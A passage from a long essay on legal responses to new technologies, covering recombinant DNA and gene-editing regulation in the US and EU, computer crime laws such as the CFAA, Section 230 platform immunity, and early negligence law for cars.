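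### Cambridge and Congress

On the day the guidelines came out, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on Harvard's plan to build a P3 laboratory. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, and some Harvard biologists wanted to stop it. In July the council asked Harvard and MIT to suspend P3 and P4 work for three months, later extended to six, while a board of residents studied the question.

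The board had eight members, including a nurse, a structural engineer and the owner of a heating-oil business, but no molecular biologist. In January 1977 it recommended letting the research proceed under the NIH guidelines with some extra safeguards. The council made these recommendations law in February. The ordinance applied to everyone in Cambridge, whoever paid for the work, so it closed the gap in the NIH guidelines within the city.

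A committee of federal agencies reported in March 1977 that existing laws, even taken together, would not reach all recombinant DNA research. Congress considered several bills to close this authority gap. Senator Edward Kennedy proposed creating an independent commission and letting cities set stricter rules than the federal ones. Congressman Paul Rogers wanted the health department to regulate the research and wanted to make it harder for cities to set stricter rules.

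None of the bills became law. Universities and the American Society for Microbiology lobbied hard against Kennedy's commission, and supporters of legislation disagreed about how far it should preempt local rules. The evidence was changing too. In June 1977 specialists in gut infections met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* lacked so many of the traits needed to spread disease that adding a few genes was very unlikely to make it cause an epidemic. Kennedy withdrew support for his own bill in September.

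The Falmouth findings were a good reason to relax the rules for that strain, and NIH began to do so in 1978. They were a weaker reason to leave companies outside the rules, because a company could work with other organisms. But no accident had happened to push a divided Congress into acting.

### Bacteria in a potato field

The early rules aimed to contain organisms. In 1976 NIH prohibited anyone subject to its guidelines from deliberately releasing them, but in 1978 it gave itself the power to make exceptions. In 1983 it approved a plan by Steven Lindow and Nickolas Panopoulos, of the University of California, Berkeley, to spray altered bacteria on potato plants.

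The bacterium, *Pseudomonas syringae*, is common on leaves and makes a protein on which ice crystals form. Without this protein, water on a plant can stay liquid a few degrees below freezing. The researchers had deleted the gene for the protein and hoped that the altered "ice-minus" bacteria would crowd out the ordinary ones and protect the crop from frost.

The Foundation on Economic Trends, run by the activist Jeremy Rifkin, and other opponents sued in September 1983. They relied on the National Environmental Policy Act, a general statute that requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major decisions. In February 1985 a federal appeals court kept the experiment on hold. According to ELR's *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985), a summary in an environmental law journal, NIH had not adequately assessed whether it needed to prepare a full impact statement.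 The judges objected mainly that NIH had barely considered whether the bacteria might spread beyond the field, and they did not find that the bacteria were dangerous.

A general law had therefore exposed a weakness in the special rules. But the environmental statute applied only to federal agencies, so it could delay a university that needed NIH's approval but not a company that needed no approval.

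The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulated the companies by treating ice-minus bacteria as a pesticide, because the bacteria were meant to displace other bacteria. It gave a test permit to Advanced Genetic Sciences, a firm in Oakland, California. Rifkin's foundation sued again, but a federal judge held in March 1986 that the permit complied with the existing pesticide law, according to ELR's *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Thomas* (1986).

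Later that month the EPA suspended the permit after learning that the firm had already injected the bacteria into trees on its roof without permission. Unlike the worries of 1974, the injections were a clear case of hidden risk. The field tests finally took place in April 1987 and caused no known harm.

### Two answers to the same technique

In June 1986 the White House science office announced the Coordinated Framework for the Regulation of Biotechnology. It was based on the premise that existing laws for particular products were broadly sufficient. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would regulate food and medicines, the EPA pesticides and certain microbes with other uses, and the Agriculture Department plants. Officials were supposed to judge a product by its characteristics, regardless of how it was developed.

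These product laws were themselves specialized regimes, but for pesticides or food rather than for genetic engineering. The American government was therefore claiming that recombinant DNA did not need a regime of its own, not that tort and contract law were enough.

The Agriculture Department had power over plant pests, meaning organisms that can injure plants. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Summary Judgment* (2024), the department's 1987 rules treated an engineered plant as a pest if its developer had used a pest to make it. This covered most engineered plants at the time, because the usual method relied on a bacterium that causes tumours in plants and naturally inserts its own DNA into them. Regulation therefore depended on how a plant was made, although under the Framework the method was not supposed to matter. When developers found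 methods that used no pest, their plants could escape the rules. In 2016 the department told a Pennsylvania State University scientist that it would not regulate a mushroom he had edited to brown more slowly.

The European Community took the opposite approach and regulated organisms according to the technique used to make them. It adopted two directives in April 1990, one on microbes kept in laboratories and factories and the other on releases into the environment. They covered any organism with genes altered in a way that does not occur naturally through mating or recombination. Before releasing one, a developer had to assess the risks and get official consent. The directives exempted mutagenesis, an older practice in which breeders expose seeds to radiation or chemicals and look for useful mutations.

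The European Community adopted the directives partly for commercial reasons. Denmark had passed its own gene technology law in 1986, and a different law in each country would have obstructed trade between them. Europe had not had worse accidents than the United States, and the science was the same in both places. A 1986 report by the OECD, a group of rich countries that included the United States and most of the Community, had found no scientific basis for laws specific to recombinant DNA.

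The two governments also disagreed about how to treat unknown risks. The Americans thought a decade of uneventful laboratory work justified treating the products like others of their kind, while the Europeans thought an unfamiliar technique was itself a reason to examine each organism first. The lack of accidents could not settle the disagreement, because it might mean either that the technique was safe or that the precautions had worked.

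Engineered varieties came to make up more than 90% of the maize, soybeans and cotton planted in the United States. The European Union approved no new engineered crops from 1998 to 2004, and for most of the period since, its farmers have commercially grown only one, an insect-resistant maize. A 2016 review by the US National Academies found no substantiated evidence that engineered foods on sale were riskier to health than conventional ones. This finding supports the American judgement about the technique, but it does not show that three agencies with separate statutes would catch every problem.

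### The StarLink test

StarLink was a maize that made its own insecticide, a bacterial protein called Cry9C. The protein withstood heat and broke down more slowly than similar proteins in tests that simulated digestion. Food allergens often have these traits, so in 1998 the EPA approved the maize only for animal feed and industrial uses. Its developer, Aventis, was supposed to ensure that farmers kept it separate from maize meant for human food.

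In September 2000 a coalition of campaign groups announced that a laboratory had found StarLink in taco shells from a supermarket. Food companies recalled about 300 products, although farmers had planted StarLink on less than 1% of the country's maize acreage. Government scientists later tested the blood of people who thought the maize had made them ill and found no evidence of an allergy to Cry9C.

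The EPA had restricted how people could use StarLink maize. The FDA was responsible for food safety but did not routinely test for StarLink. No agency checked that the maize was kept separate, and it mixed with other maize in fields, trucks and storage bins. A test paid for by opponents uncovered the problem. The division of labour between agencies was only partly to blame, because a single biotechnology agency could also have assumed that farmers and grain dealers would keep apart two kinds of maize that look identical. The EPA later decided not to approve a crop only for animals if it was likely to end up in human food.

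General-purpose law handled the aftermath rather well. A federal judge let maize farmers sue for negligence and nuisance in 2002, and the companies behind StarLink settled with them for about $110 million the next year. In 2006, an unapproved engineered rice turned up in the American harvest and export prices fell. Its developer, Bayer, eventually agreed to pay farmers up to $750 million. In both cases, a genetic test could trace the contamination to a wealthy company. Victims of an infection from a laboratory, the fear of 1974, would have had neither a test to trace its source nor a wealthy company to sue.

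### Gene editing reopens the question

CRISPR, a tool that researchers described in 2012, lets them change DNA at a chosen place, sometimes by a single letter. Nature or an older breeding method could sometimes have produced the same change. This caused difficulties for both systems, because their rules defined what they covered in terms of older techniques.

In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the exemption for mutagenesis did not cover methods developed mostly since 2001, when the EU replaced its 1990 directive on releases. Two plants could now have identical DNA, so that an inspector could not tell them apart, and still need different treatment. A plant changed with radiation was exempt, but one changed with CRISPR needed full authorization. The European Commission concluded in 2021 that the old law was not fit for plants made with the newer methods. This was a very clear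 case of a law fitting a technology poorly, although the law came from a specialized regime.

On 17 June 2026, the European Parliament and Council adopted the *Regulation on Plants Obtained by Certain New Genomic Techniques and Their Products*. It applies to plants with edited DNA or with added genes from species the plants could in principle breed with. A plant falls into category 1 if its changes could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding. The regulation defines this category by limits on the size and number of changes, and allows more changes in plants with more copies of their genome. Once officials confirm that a plant qualifies, it is exempt from the law on genetically modified organisms. The other plants go into category 2 and stay under that law, with some adaptations.

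Plants edited to tolerate herbicides or to make known insecticides cannot enter category 1. The European Parliament and Council exclude herbicide-tolerant plants because careless use can breed resistant weeds, but they concede that this happens "regardless of the breeding technique". The rule does not apply to a conventionally bred plant with the same tolerance, so the breeding method still matters in the reformed law. Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti (2026) point out in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* that the reform also leaves out farm animals and microbes.

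The United States had meanwhile tried to relax its own rules. The Agriculture Department's plant inspection service, APHIS, began revising them in 2004 and withdrew two proposals, the first of which had drawn more than 88,000 comments. In 2020 it exempted plants that conventional breeding could have produced, and others with traits it had already found safe. The revision took sixteen years, which is good evidence for Dickinson's complaint that agency rules change too slowly.

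Farm and environmental groups sued, and on 2 December 2024 a judge of the US District Court for the Northern District of California struck the new rules down. He ruled that APHIS had failed to explain two of its choices, not that the exempted plants were dangerous. APHIS had justified the exemption for conventional breeding with a 1989 study, but ignored a 2002 study's conclusion that the risks of conventionally bred crops should not be assumed acceptable. It had also decided not to use its power over noxious weeds, although it had warned in 2017 that harmful plants could "entirely escape regulation" if the rules covered only plant pests. The judge agreed with APHIS that Congress had not required it to use that power, but ruled that it still had to explain why it had changed its position.

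APHIS returned to its earlier rules and restarted its old procedures between January and March 2025, according to its *Court Vacatur of 2020 Biotechnology Regulations*. Those procedures are in regular use again. Bergeson (2026), in *APHIS Seeks Comment on Petition Seeking Determination of Nonregulated Status for Corn*, describes a petition from the seed company Pioneer, announced by the agency in November, asking it to stop regulating an insect-resistant maize. Developers can also ask whether the rules cover a plant at all. Many edited plants are not covered because their developers used no plant pest.

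The new European law took effect on 16 July 2026 but will not apply until 17 July 2028, the European Commission says, and the detailed rules for checking category 1 plants are still to come. Slovakia and a group that includes a German organic plant-breeding association have challenged the law in the EU's courts, according to *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules*, a report by GMWatch, which campaigns against genetically modified crops. Until the law applies, a European breeder who uses CRISPR to change one letter of a wheat plant's DNA still needs full authorization to sell the plant, while a breeder who makes the same change with radiation does not.

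## Computer networks: hacking statutes and immunity for online platforms

Unlike the first biotechnology rules, hacking laws followed real incidents in which people had broken into computers and prosecutors struggled to find a crime that covered it. Congress also passed a special law that protects online services from lawsuits over what their users write, less than a year after a trial judge's ruling in New York. Courts handled other disputes about computers fairly well under ordinary contract and tort law.

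### A password is not a forged document

In the 1980s British Telecom ran Prestel, a service that sent pages of information to customers over the telephone line. A customer typed in an identification number and a password, and the computer checked both against its records. Between October 1984 and January 1985, Robert Schifreen and Stephen Gold repeatedly logged in with other people's details. They altered stored data and ran up charges on customers' accounts, mainly to show off their skill.

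English law had no offence of entering a computer without permission, so prosecutors charged Schifreen and Gold with forgery. The Forgery and Counterfeiting Act 1981 punished anyone who made a "false instrument" for somebody to accept as genuine. The instrument could be a disc, tape or other device that stored information, and the deceived party could be a machine. But the two men had not made a disc or tape, and at the end of the trial the judge had to ask the prosecutor what the instrument was. The Crown later argued that it was a part of Prestel's own computer, which briefly held the number and password while checking them.

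A jury convicted both men in 1986, but the Court of Appeal overturned the convictions. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, upheld that decision in *Regina -v- Stephen William Gold, and Robert Jonathan Schifreen* (1988). Lord Brandon reasoned that recording or storing something means keeping it for an appreciable time so that someone can retrieve it, whereas Prestel's computer wiped the details once it had checked them. The Court of Appeal had also noted that the prosecution's theory made the same part of the computer both the forged object and the victim of the deception. It called the case a "Procrustean attempt" to fit the facts to the Act, after the robber in Greek myth who stretched his guests or cut off their legs to fit his bed.

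Five days after the Lords' ruling, a minister told Parliament that the government was waiting for a report from the Law Commission, which advises on law reform (Hansard). The Commission recommended new offences in 1989, and a bill introduced by backbench MP Michael Colvin became the Computer Misuse Act 1990.

Prosecutors had also tried the law of criminal damage, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Computer Misuse Act 1990*. It had worked in 1986 against an employee who erased the programs that controlled a power saw, but it did not cover an intruder who only looked around. The basic offence in the 1990 Act requires no damage, but the intruder must intend to access a program or data and know that the access is unauthorized. The justification, according to Wilson's *Computer (Mis)use and the Law* (2019), was that such break-ins were a new kind of wrong because they compromise a computer's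 integrity. An owner who discovers an intruder may have to check the whole system even if nothing has changed.

### The ILOVEYOU virus

On 4 May 2000 people around the world began receiving emails with the subject line "ILOVEYOU" and what looked like a love letter attached. Opening the attachment destroyed files and sent the same message to everyone in the victim's address book. CBS News reported estimates of up to $10 billion in damage. Investigators traced the virus to Onel de Guzman, a former computer student in the Philippines, whose college had rejected his thesis. He said at the time that he might have released it by accident, and admitted twenty years later that he had written it.

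The Philippines had no law against hacking. According to The Philippine Star's *Justice slow in catching up with Love Bug suspect* (2001), investigators charged de Guzman with theft and with breaking a 1998 law on "access devices". That law covered using credit cards, account numbers or passwords to get money, goods or services. Pinsent Masons' *lack of law for love bug case* reports that the justice department's chief lawyer found nothing about hacking in the 1998 law. The department dropped the charges in August.

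By then the country did have a suitable law, which President Joseph Estrada had signed in June, but it could not apply to something done in May. Cutler (2000), in *Philippines / Cyber Law*, notes that the bill had been before the Philippine Congress for four years. The liability gap therefore existed before the virus, which triggered the law's passage.

Judges have more difficulty filling gaps in criminal law than in tort. When a Chicago judge protected the *Tribune*'s radio station in 1926, he applied a principle from water law to the station's competitor. A criminal court that borrowed principles so freely would punish people for acts they could not have known were crimes. The first people to commit a new kind of wrongdoing therefore tend to go free if the old offences don't cover it.

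A gap in one country's law also affects others, because countries usually extradite people only for acts that are crimes in both places. Most of the virus's victims were outside the Philippines, but their governments could not put de Guzman on trial. Sosa, a Philippine police official, concluded that countries needed both domestic laws and international agreements to deny such offenders a safe haven. In 2001, the Council of Europe opened for signature a treaty that requires participating countries to outlaw unauthorized access to computers.

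### Theft with nothing missing

American prosecutors had faced the same difficulties in the 1970s. Hacking resembles trespass or burglary, but Kerr (2003) explains in *Cybercrime's Scope* that those crimes generally required part of the intruder's body to cross a threshold. He could not find any case in which a hacker was prosecuted for either crime.

Theft law was more promising, because it could cover things with no physical form. Someone who taps a power line takes electricity, and the power company has less to sell. But when Seidlitz used a stolen password to copy his former employer's software, the employer still had the original. A federal appeals court upheld his fraud conviction in 1978 without really explaining what the employer had lost.

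Kerr found that judges tended to convict only when computer misuse had done real harm. A corrupt drug enforcement agent who looked up the names of undercover colleagues to sell to dealers was guilty of taking government property, but a defence intelligence employee who stored hundreds of documents about ballroom dancing on a classified computer was not. These results were sensible but hard to predict from the law of theft. In 1989 and 1990, two New York judges disagreed about whether someone who knew a stolen calling-card number possessed stolen property, though both cases involved men who seemed to be selling cheap long-distance calls at the same bus terminal.

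Some of these cases came after Congress had passed a computer crime law, so they did not influence it. But they show that the law of theft had not become much clearer as courts applied it.

In 1980 Donald Ingraham, a state prosecutor, made a good case for a new offence of hacking. He imagined a law that punished theft but not burglary. A shopkeeper who caught an intruder before he took anything would have to calculate the value of the floor space the intruder had occupied. Hacking cases required similar calculations, although the owner objected to the intrusion itself.

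Joseph Olivenbaum, a law professor, later argued that computer crimes were close enough to old crimes for Congress to repeal its computer crime statute and rely on trespass. Kerr answered that there was no general federal trespass law, only rules for places such as military bases and national parks. Congress would have had to write such a law and extend it to computers.

### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

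A Senate committee published a study of computer abuse in 1976, Florida passed the first state computer crime law in 1978, and Congress passed a federal one in 1984. Many accounts trace the federal law to *WarGames*, a 1983 film in which a teenager breaks into a military computer, mistakes it for a video game and nearly starts a nuclear war. Since the Senate study came first, the film probably only sped up the law. *Cybercrime and the Law* (Berris, 2023) reports that President Reagan asked his advisers whether the film's plot could happen, and that a House committee mentioned the film in its report on the bill.

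In 1983 a group of adolescents called the 414 Gang got into a computer at the Memorial Sloan-Kettering cancer centre in New York. They could have changed patients' radiation doses, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986* (1986). The committee also cited a survey in which more than half of 283 organizations said they had been victims of computer crime. This figure may be too high, because the surveyors had approached about 1,000 organizations and victims had more reason to reply.

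The 1984 law covered only national security secrets, financial records and government computers. In the *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986* (CFAA), Congress added offences of fraud, damage and trading in passwords. It also changed the mental state required for some offences from "knowingly" to "intentionally". The Senate committee feared that, under the old wording, someone who knowingly logged on to a computer and then opened the wrong file by accident might be guilty. It expected such a person to leave at once, and thought that anyone who deliberately stayed should face prosecution.

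Under the current text, in the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, the required state of mind depends on the offence:

| Conduct | What the prosecutor must prove about the accused's state of mind |
|---|---|
| Getting information through unauthorized access | Meant to get access without permission or beyond it |
| Entering a non-public federal computer | Meant to enter without permission |
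| Using unauthorized access to commit fraud | Acted knowingly and meant to defraud |
| Sending a program or command that does damage | Sent it knowingly and meant to do damage |
| Doing damage after breaking in | Meant to break in, and was reckless about damage |
| Doing damage and causing loss after breaking in | Meant to break in; no proof needed about the damage |
| Trading in passwords | Acted knowingly and meant to defraud |
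| Threatening a computer or its data for money | Meant to extort |
| Passing on or keeping defence secrets after breaking in | Broke in knowingly, had reason to think the secrets could harm the country or help another, and acted wilfully |

Carelessness alone is not enough for any of these crimes, but an intruder can be punished for damage he never expected. For a first offender who causes at least $5,000 of loss, the maximum sentence is normally ten years if he intended the damage, five if he was reckless, and one otherwise.

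Since 1994 victims have also been able to sue the intruder under the CFAA, but they cannot use it to sue anyone for negligently designing software or hardware. If a company sells a program with an obvious security hole, its customers have to rely on contract or tort law.

### A law that covered too much

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) punishes people who access a computer "without authorization" or exceed their authorized access. Congress never defined authorization. Most employers tell staff to use their computers only for work, and most websites have terms of use that few people read. If breaking such a rule means exceeding authorized access, an employee who checks football scores on a work computer could be committing a federal crime.

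The senators saw part of this danger in 1986. They kept "exceeds authorized access" out of the offence about government computers because they thought an official who briefly looked at the wrong file deserved discipline rather than prosecution. They left the phrase in the offence of obtaining information, which then covered only financial records. Congress later extended that offence to information on any computer used in interstate commerce, a category that now includes almost anything connected to the internet.

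By 2003 several civil courts had treated breaches of website rules as unauthorized access. Kerr warned that these rulings might make millions of Americans criminals, since courts normally read a statute the same way in civil and criminal cases. He proposed that only someone who got around a technical barrier, such as a password check, should be guilty.

The US Supreme Court narrowed the law in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). In an FBI sting, an acquaintance offered Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, about $5,000 to search the police database and find out whether a woman was an undercover officer. Van Buren ran her licence plate using his own valid login, and a court sentenced him to 18 months in prison.

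Justice Barrett, writing for the majority, ruled that Van Buren had not broken the CFAA. She compared access to a gate that is either up or down. The gate was up for Van Buren because he was entitled to look up licence plates, whatever his reason. She relied mainly on the statute's wording, but added that the government's reading would criminalize a "breathtaking amount" of ordinary computer use, such as embellishing an online dating profile.

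In a footnote to *Van Buren*, the Court left open whether a contract or policy could count as a gate. Berris describes how lower courts have since differed. A federal appeals court held in 2022 that a website anyone can visit has no gate, so copying data from it is not unauthorized access. A judge in Utah had earlier let a jury decide whether someone broke the law by guessing the addresses of pages he believed were meant to be private. Sacharoff (2020), in *Criminal Trespass and Computer Crime*, thinks courts have focused on the wrong word and should limit the law through its mental-state requirement.

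Too much conduct had gone unpunished under theft law because it required a loss. The statute that replaced it did not define permission and came to prohibit too much, a problem the Supreme Court began to correct only after 35 years.

### Publishers and distributors

Defamation law, which covers false statements that damage someone's reputation, was also hard to apply to computer networks. A newspaper that prints a reader's defamatory letter is a publisher and is liable much as if it had written the letter. A bookshop or newsstand is a distributor and is liable only if it knew or had reason to know about the defamatory statement. The distinction makes sense because a newspaper chooses which letters to print, while a bookseller cannot read every book.

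CompuServe, an early online service, carried a daily newsletter called *Rumorville USA*. The creators of a competing newsletter sued CompuServe in New York because *Rumorville* had called their business a "start-up scam". In Cubby v. CompuServe (1991), a federal judge compared CompuServe to a library because an outside firm uploaded the newsletter and CompuServe had no chance to read it first. The judge therefore treated CompuServe as a distributor, and it won because it had not known about the statements.

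Prodigy, a competitor, advertised itself as a service for families. It screened messages for offensive words, published guidelines and appointed people to enforce them on its discussion boards. In October 1994 an anonymous user wrote on one of the boards that Stratton Oakmont, a brokerage firm, had committed fraud. The firm sued Prodigy for $200 million. In Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy (1995), a New York trial judge ruled that Prodigy had made itself a publisher by controlling what people posted.

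Prodigy's users were posting about 60,000 messages a day. At a minute each, reading them all would have taken 1,000 hours of work daily, which Prodigy could hardly have managed. The judge acknowledged that its choice to moderate had opened it to greater liability, so it would have been safer leaving the insults and obscenities alone. This is a particularly clear example of conflicting rulings, because the law favoured the service that had made less effort to moderate. Stratton Oakmont turned out to be a fraud, and its president later pleaded guilty to crimes.

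### Section 230

Congressmen Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden responded to the Prodigy ruling by drafting what became Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which President Clinton signed in February 1996. Under Section 230, no online service is to be "treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that somebody else provides. A separate clause protects a service that in good faith removes material it finds objectionable. A person injured by a message can still sue whoever wrote it. Section 230 does not apply to federal crimes or to intellectual property, and in 2018 Congress added exceptions for sex trafficking.

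The text of Section 230 mentions publishers but not distributors, so a service might still have been liable once someone had told it about a defamatory message. The case that decided this began in April 1995, days after the Oklahoma City bombing. An anonymous AOL user advertised T-shirts with jokes about the dead and gave the phone number of Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with the advertisement. Zeran soon got an abusive call about every two minutes. He complained to AOL, which took the advertisement down, but new ones appeared.

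In Zeran v. America Online (1997), a federal appeals court held that distributors were a kind of publisher, so Section 230 protected AOL even after Zeran complained. The judges worried that if complaints made services liable, they would delete whatever anyone complained about, true or false, because deleting would be easier than investigating. Other courts followed this reading.

Zeran never found out who had posted the advertisements, so he had nobody else to sue. Congress had written the law to resolve conflicting rulings, but the courts' reading of it created a liability gap for people injured by anonymous users.

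### Notice and takedown

Copyright developed differently because Section 230 excluded it. Copying a protected work is an infringement even if the copier does not know it is protected. In 1993 a Florida judge held the operator of an electronic bulletin board liable for photographs that users had uploaded, although the operator said he had not known about them.

Two years later a California judge reached a more workable result under the same statute. Dennis Erlich, a former Scientology minister, had posted the church's writings to an online discussion group, and the holders of the copyrights sued his internet provider, Netcom. The judge ruled that automatically copying what users sent did not make Netcom itself an infringer. But Netcom could be liable for contributing to the infringement if it knew or should have known about the postings and failed to act.

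Congress turned a version of this rule into a detailed procedure in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. A copyright owner sends a notice that identifies the material, and the service keeps its protection from damages by promptly removing the material. The user can object, and the service then restores the material after 10 to 14 business days unless the owner goes to court. A service must also have a policy of expelling repeat infringers.

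The *Zeran* judges' prediction about complaints has partly come true for copyright. Jennifer Urban and colleagues found in 2016 that nearly 30% of a large sample of automated takedown notices were questionable. The problem would probably be worse for defamation, because a host can compare two copies of a song but has no easy way to find out whether a stockbroker has committed fraud.

### Would the courts have sorted it out?

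Congress overrode the Prodigy decision less than nine months after a single trial judge made it. The parties had settled, so no appeals court reviewed it. New York's highest court considered a similar question in Lunney v. Prodigy (1999), after an impostor used a teenager's name to send abusive messages. It relied on the common law, not Section 230, and ruled that Prodigy was not the publisher even though it screened some messages for vulgar language. Lunney and the Netcom case are good evidence that judges could have removed the penalty for moderation themselves.

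Waiting for the courts would have prolonged the uncertainty for online services. The Lunney decision came more than four years after Stratton Oakmont's victory, and it applied only in New York. Every other state has its own defamation law, so a service with users nationwide would have had to plan for the strictest one.

Courts would also have been unlikely to go as far as Section 230 did. Under the ordinary distributor rule, a service becomes liable once it knows about a defamatory statement. Parliament had kept much of that rule in England, where a judge held in 1999 that an internet provider had no defence after it ignored a physicist's complaint about a forged message. The provider paid the physicist to settle. American judges applying the old categories would probably have reached a similar result. The Prodigy ruling therefore justified a law protecting moderation, but did not by itself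 justify protecting services that knowingly left defamatory messages up.

### Section 230 in 2026

Recent plaintiffs have tried to avoid Section 230 by suing over the design of a service instead of its users' messages. In 2021 a federal appeals court let parents whose sons had died in a high-speed crash sue Snapchat over a filter that displayed a user's speed. In 2024 another court ruled that Section 230 did not protect TikTok's automated recommendations because they were the company's own speech. Courts have thus begun to apply ordinary tort law to some claims against platforms again, although Congress has not repealed the immunity.

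A Los Angeles court has gone further, with a verdict against Meta and Google for harming a young woman's mental health. According to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*, Meta asked the judge to throw out the verdict, arguing that the woman had been addicted to what other people posted, not to the platforms.

In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held in California v. Meta that Section 230 is a defence against liability rather than a right not to be sued, so a company that fails to get a case dismissed early cannot appeal immediately. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, objects that services of every size will have to fight long and expensive cases. Mike Masnick similarly argues in Techdirt's *section 230* that quick dismissal was the law's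 main benefit.

Online platforms won a different case late that July, when a federal appeals court blocked a Texas law that would have made them monitor and filter content. But Calvert (2026), in *A Win for Social Media Platforms in Texas*, warns that one judge's dissent would undermine Section 230.

The immunity was still in force in November, when Doctorow (2026) defended it in *Without CDA 230, Facebook will own the internet forever* because small online communities are the most vulnerable to legal threats. This argument is stronger against outright repeal than against the design cases. A volunteer who runs a gardening forum could not afford even a lawsuit she would win, but she is also unlikely to have built a recommendation system that harms teenagers' sleep.

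### Where contract and tort law coped

Software buyers often could not read the licence terms until they had paid and opened the box, so it was unclear whether contract law bound them to those terms. ProCD had spent more than $10 million compiling telephone listings, which it sold to consumers for about $150 and to businesses for more. Matthew Zeidenberg bought the consumer version, ignored the licence that limited him to non-commercial use, and sold access to the listings on the internet. Copyright was little help to ProCD because it does not protect facts such as a person's phone number.

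In ProCD v. Zeidenberg (1996), a federal appeals court enforced a software licence whose terms the buyer could read only after purchase. Judge Easterbrook, who dismissed "the law of the horse" the same year, treated the case as an ordinary sale. He reasoned that people buy insurance and airline tickets before they see every term, and that Zeidenberg could have returned the software for a refund if he disliked the licence. He added that without enforceable terms, ProCD might have had to charge everyone the same higher price.

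Critics replied that hardly anybody reads such licences, so buyers do not really agree to them. Judges have handled the worst cases with the general rule that people must have reasonable notice of terms. In 2002 another appeals court refused to enforce a licence against people who had downloaded free software from Netscape, because they could download the software without scrolling down to the licence.

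To keep unwanted visitors off their computers, companies turned to trespass to chattels, an old tort about interfering with someone's movable goods. Bidder's Edge ran a website that let people compare auctions, and its software looked up eBay's listings about 100,000 times a day, or about 1.5% of the requests eBay received. A judge nevertheless ordered Bidder's Edge to stop in 2000, reasoning that if many other companies did the same, eBay's computers might slow down or crash.

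Some people worried that the ruling might let website owners forbid any use they disliked. California's highest court set a limit in Intel v. Hamidi (2003). Ken Hamidi, a former Intel engineer, had sent six mass emails criticizing the company to as many as 35,000 employees. Intel claimed he had trespassed on its computers, but the court ruled against it four to three. Trespass to chattels, unlike trespass to land, requires some harm to the property. Hamidi's emails had neither damaged Intel's system nor slowed it down, and Intel was really objecting to their content.

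This rule was more selective than the early civil rulings under the CFAA, but it still let a company stop someone who was overloading its computers. It was less useful against junk email, the problem Lessig had suggested using trespass law to address in 1999. A single spammer may send each company too few messages to slow its computers, and few recipients would find a lawsuit worth the cost. Congress passed a law on junk email in December 2003, less than six months after Intel lost.

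## Cars: a deadly technology that stayed under negligence law

Railways, radio, aviation, biotechnology and computer networks all came under special law, so those five cases cannot show whether a technology can do great harm without getting special law. Cars killed more people than any of them. American lawmakers wrote many rules about driving, but for most of the twentieth century they left liability for crashes to negligence law.

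### The death toll

These figures come from FHWA's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2026), a table published by the Federal Highway Administration:

| Year | Registered vehicles | Deaths | Deaths per 100 million vehicle-miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 8,000 | 36 | 36.0 |
| 1910 | 468,500 | 1,599 | 44.7 |
| 1920 | 9.2 million | 12,155 | 25.5 |
| 1930 | 26.7 million | 31,204 | 15.1 |
| 1940 | 32.5 million | 32,914 | 10.9 |

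By the end of 1939, road crashes had killed almost 590,000 people in America. Railways at their worst killed roughly 10,000 people a year, including people walking on the tracks, and annual road deaths passed that number in 1918. Flying was more dangerous per mile than driving, but Americans drove nearly 200 billion miles in 1929. Between 1910 and 1940, the road death rate per mile fell by three-quarters, while the distance driven grew more than eightyfold.

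### Horses, mules and motor cars

Some of the earliest lawsuits were about horses that bolted at the sight of a car. In *Indiana Springs Co. v. Brown*, a runaway horse overturned a buggy and threw out the plaintiff. The court held that driving a car on a public road was not negligent in itself, and that cars had the same right to the road as other vehicles. In a similar New York case, *Nason v. West*, the judge gave the example of a man driving a prairie wagon and four oxen through a city, who would not be liable for frightening horses if he took due care.

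Graham (2012), in *Of Frightened Horses and Autonomous Vehicles*, observes that the first cases about an invention may be unlike later ones but still leave rules that last surprisingly long. Cars fit this pattern. Horses soon disappeared from the roads, but an injured person still had to prove that somebody had driven carelessly.

Graham also warns that courts choose analogies based on outward form, and that such analogies fit less well over time. A car looked like a carriage and used the same roads. Jain (2004), in *Dangerous Instrumentality*, argues that judges could instead have compared it to the steamship or the railway, which Congress regulated for safety, and that the carriage analogy favoured drivers and manufacturers over bystanders.

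Jain's main example is Lewis v. Amorous, a 1907 Georgia case. Percy Pybus, aged 19 and unlicensed, had driven into a group of children skating on an Atlanta street and killed a nine-year-old boy. The car belonged to Martin Amorous, whose son had lent it to Pybus. The boy's mother sued Amorous and the owners of the garage that kept the car. She argued that a car was a "dangerous instrumentality", a legal category that included dynamite and savage animals, and that its owner should therefore be liable for the harm it caused.

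The court rejected her claim. It wrote that cars did not belong with "bad dogs, vicious bulls, evil-disposed mules, and the like", and that people should instead fear "the ferocity of those who drive them". Courts in most other states agreed that a car was not dangerous enough to make its lender liable, including the Illinois Supreme Court in *Arkin v. Page* (1919). English judges came close to making car owners strictly liable before the First World War, but they too settled on negligence.

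The Georgia court was right that most crashes involve a driver's mistake, but its answer did not address the accidents that happen even when everyone drives carefully. By Shavell's reasoning, people who do not pay for those accidents will drive too much. Graham also notes that an invention's unreasonable risks can be hard to separate from its benefits. A car's speed makes it both useful and deadly, so a court could not easily say how much of the danger was excessive.

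### Making the owner pay

Florida disagreed with the majority. In *S. Cotton Oil Co. v. Anderson* (1920), a case before the Supreme Court of Florida, a company's cashier had injured a man while driving a company car. According to Carpenter's *The Dangerous Instrumentality Doctrine* (1952), the cashier was fetching an acquaintance's raincoat at the time, so his employer might have escaped liability under the usual rules.

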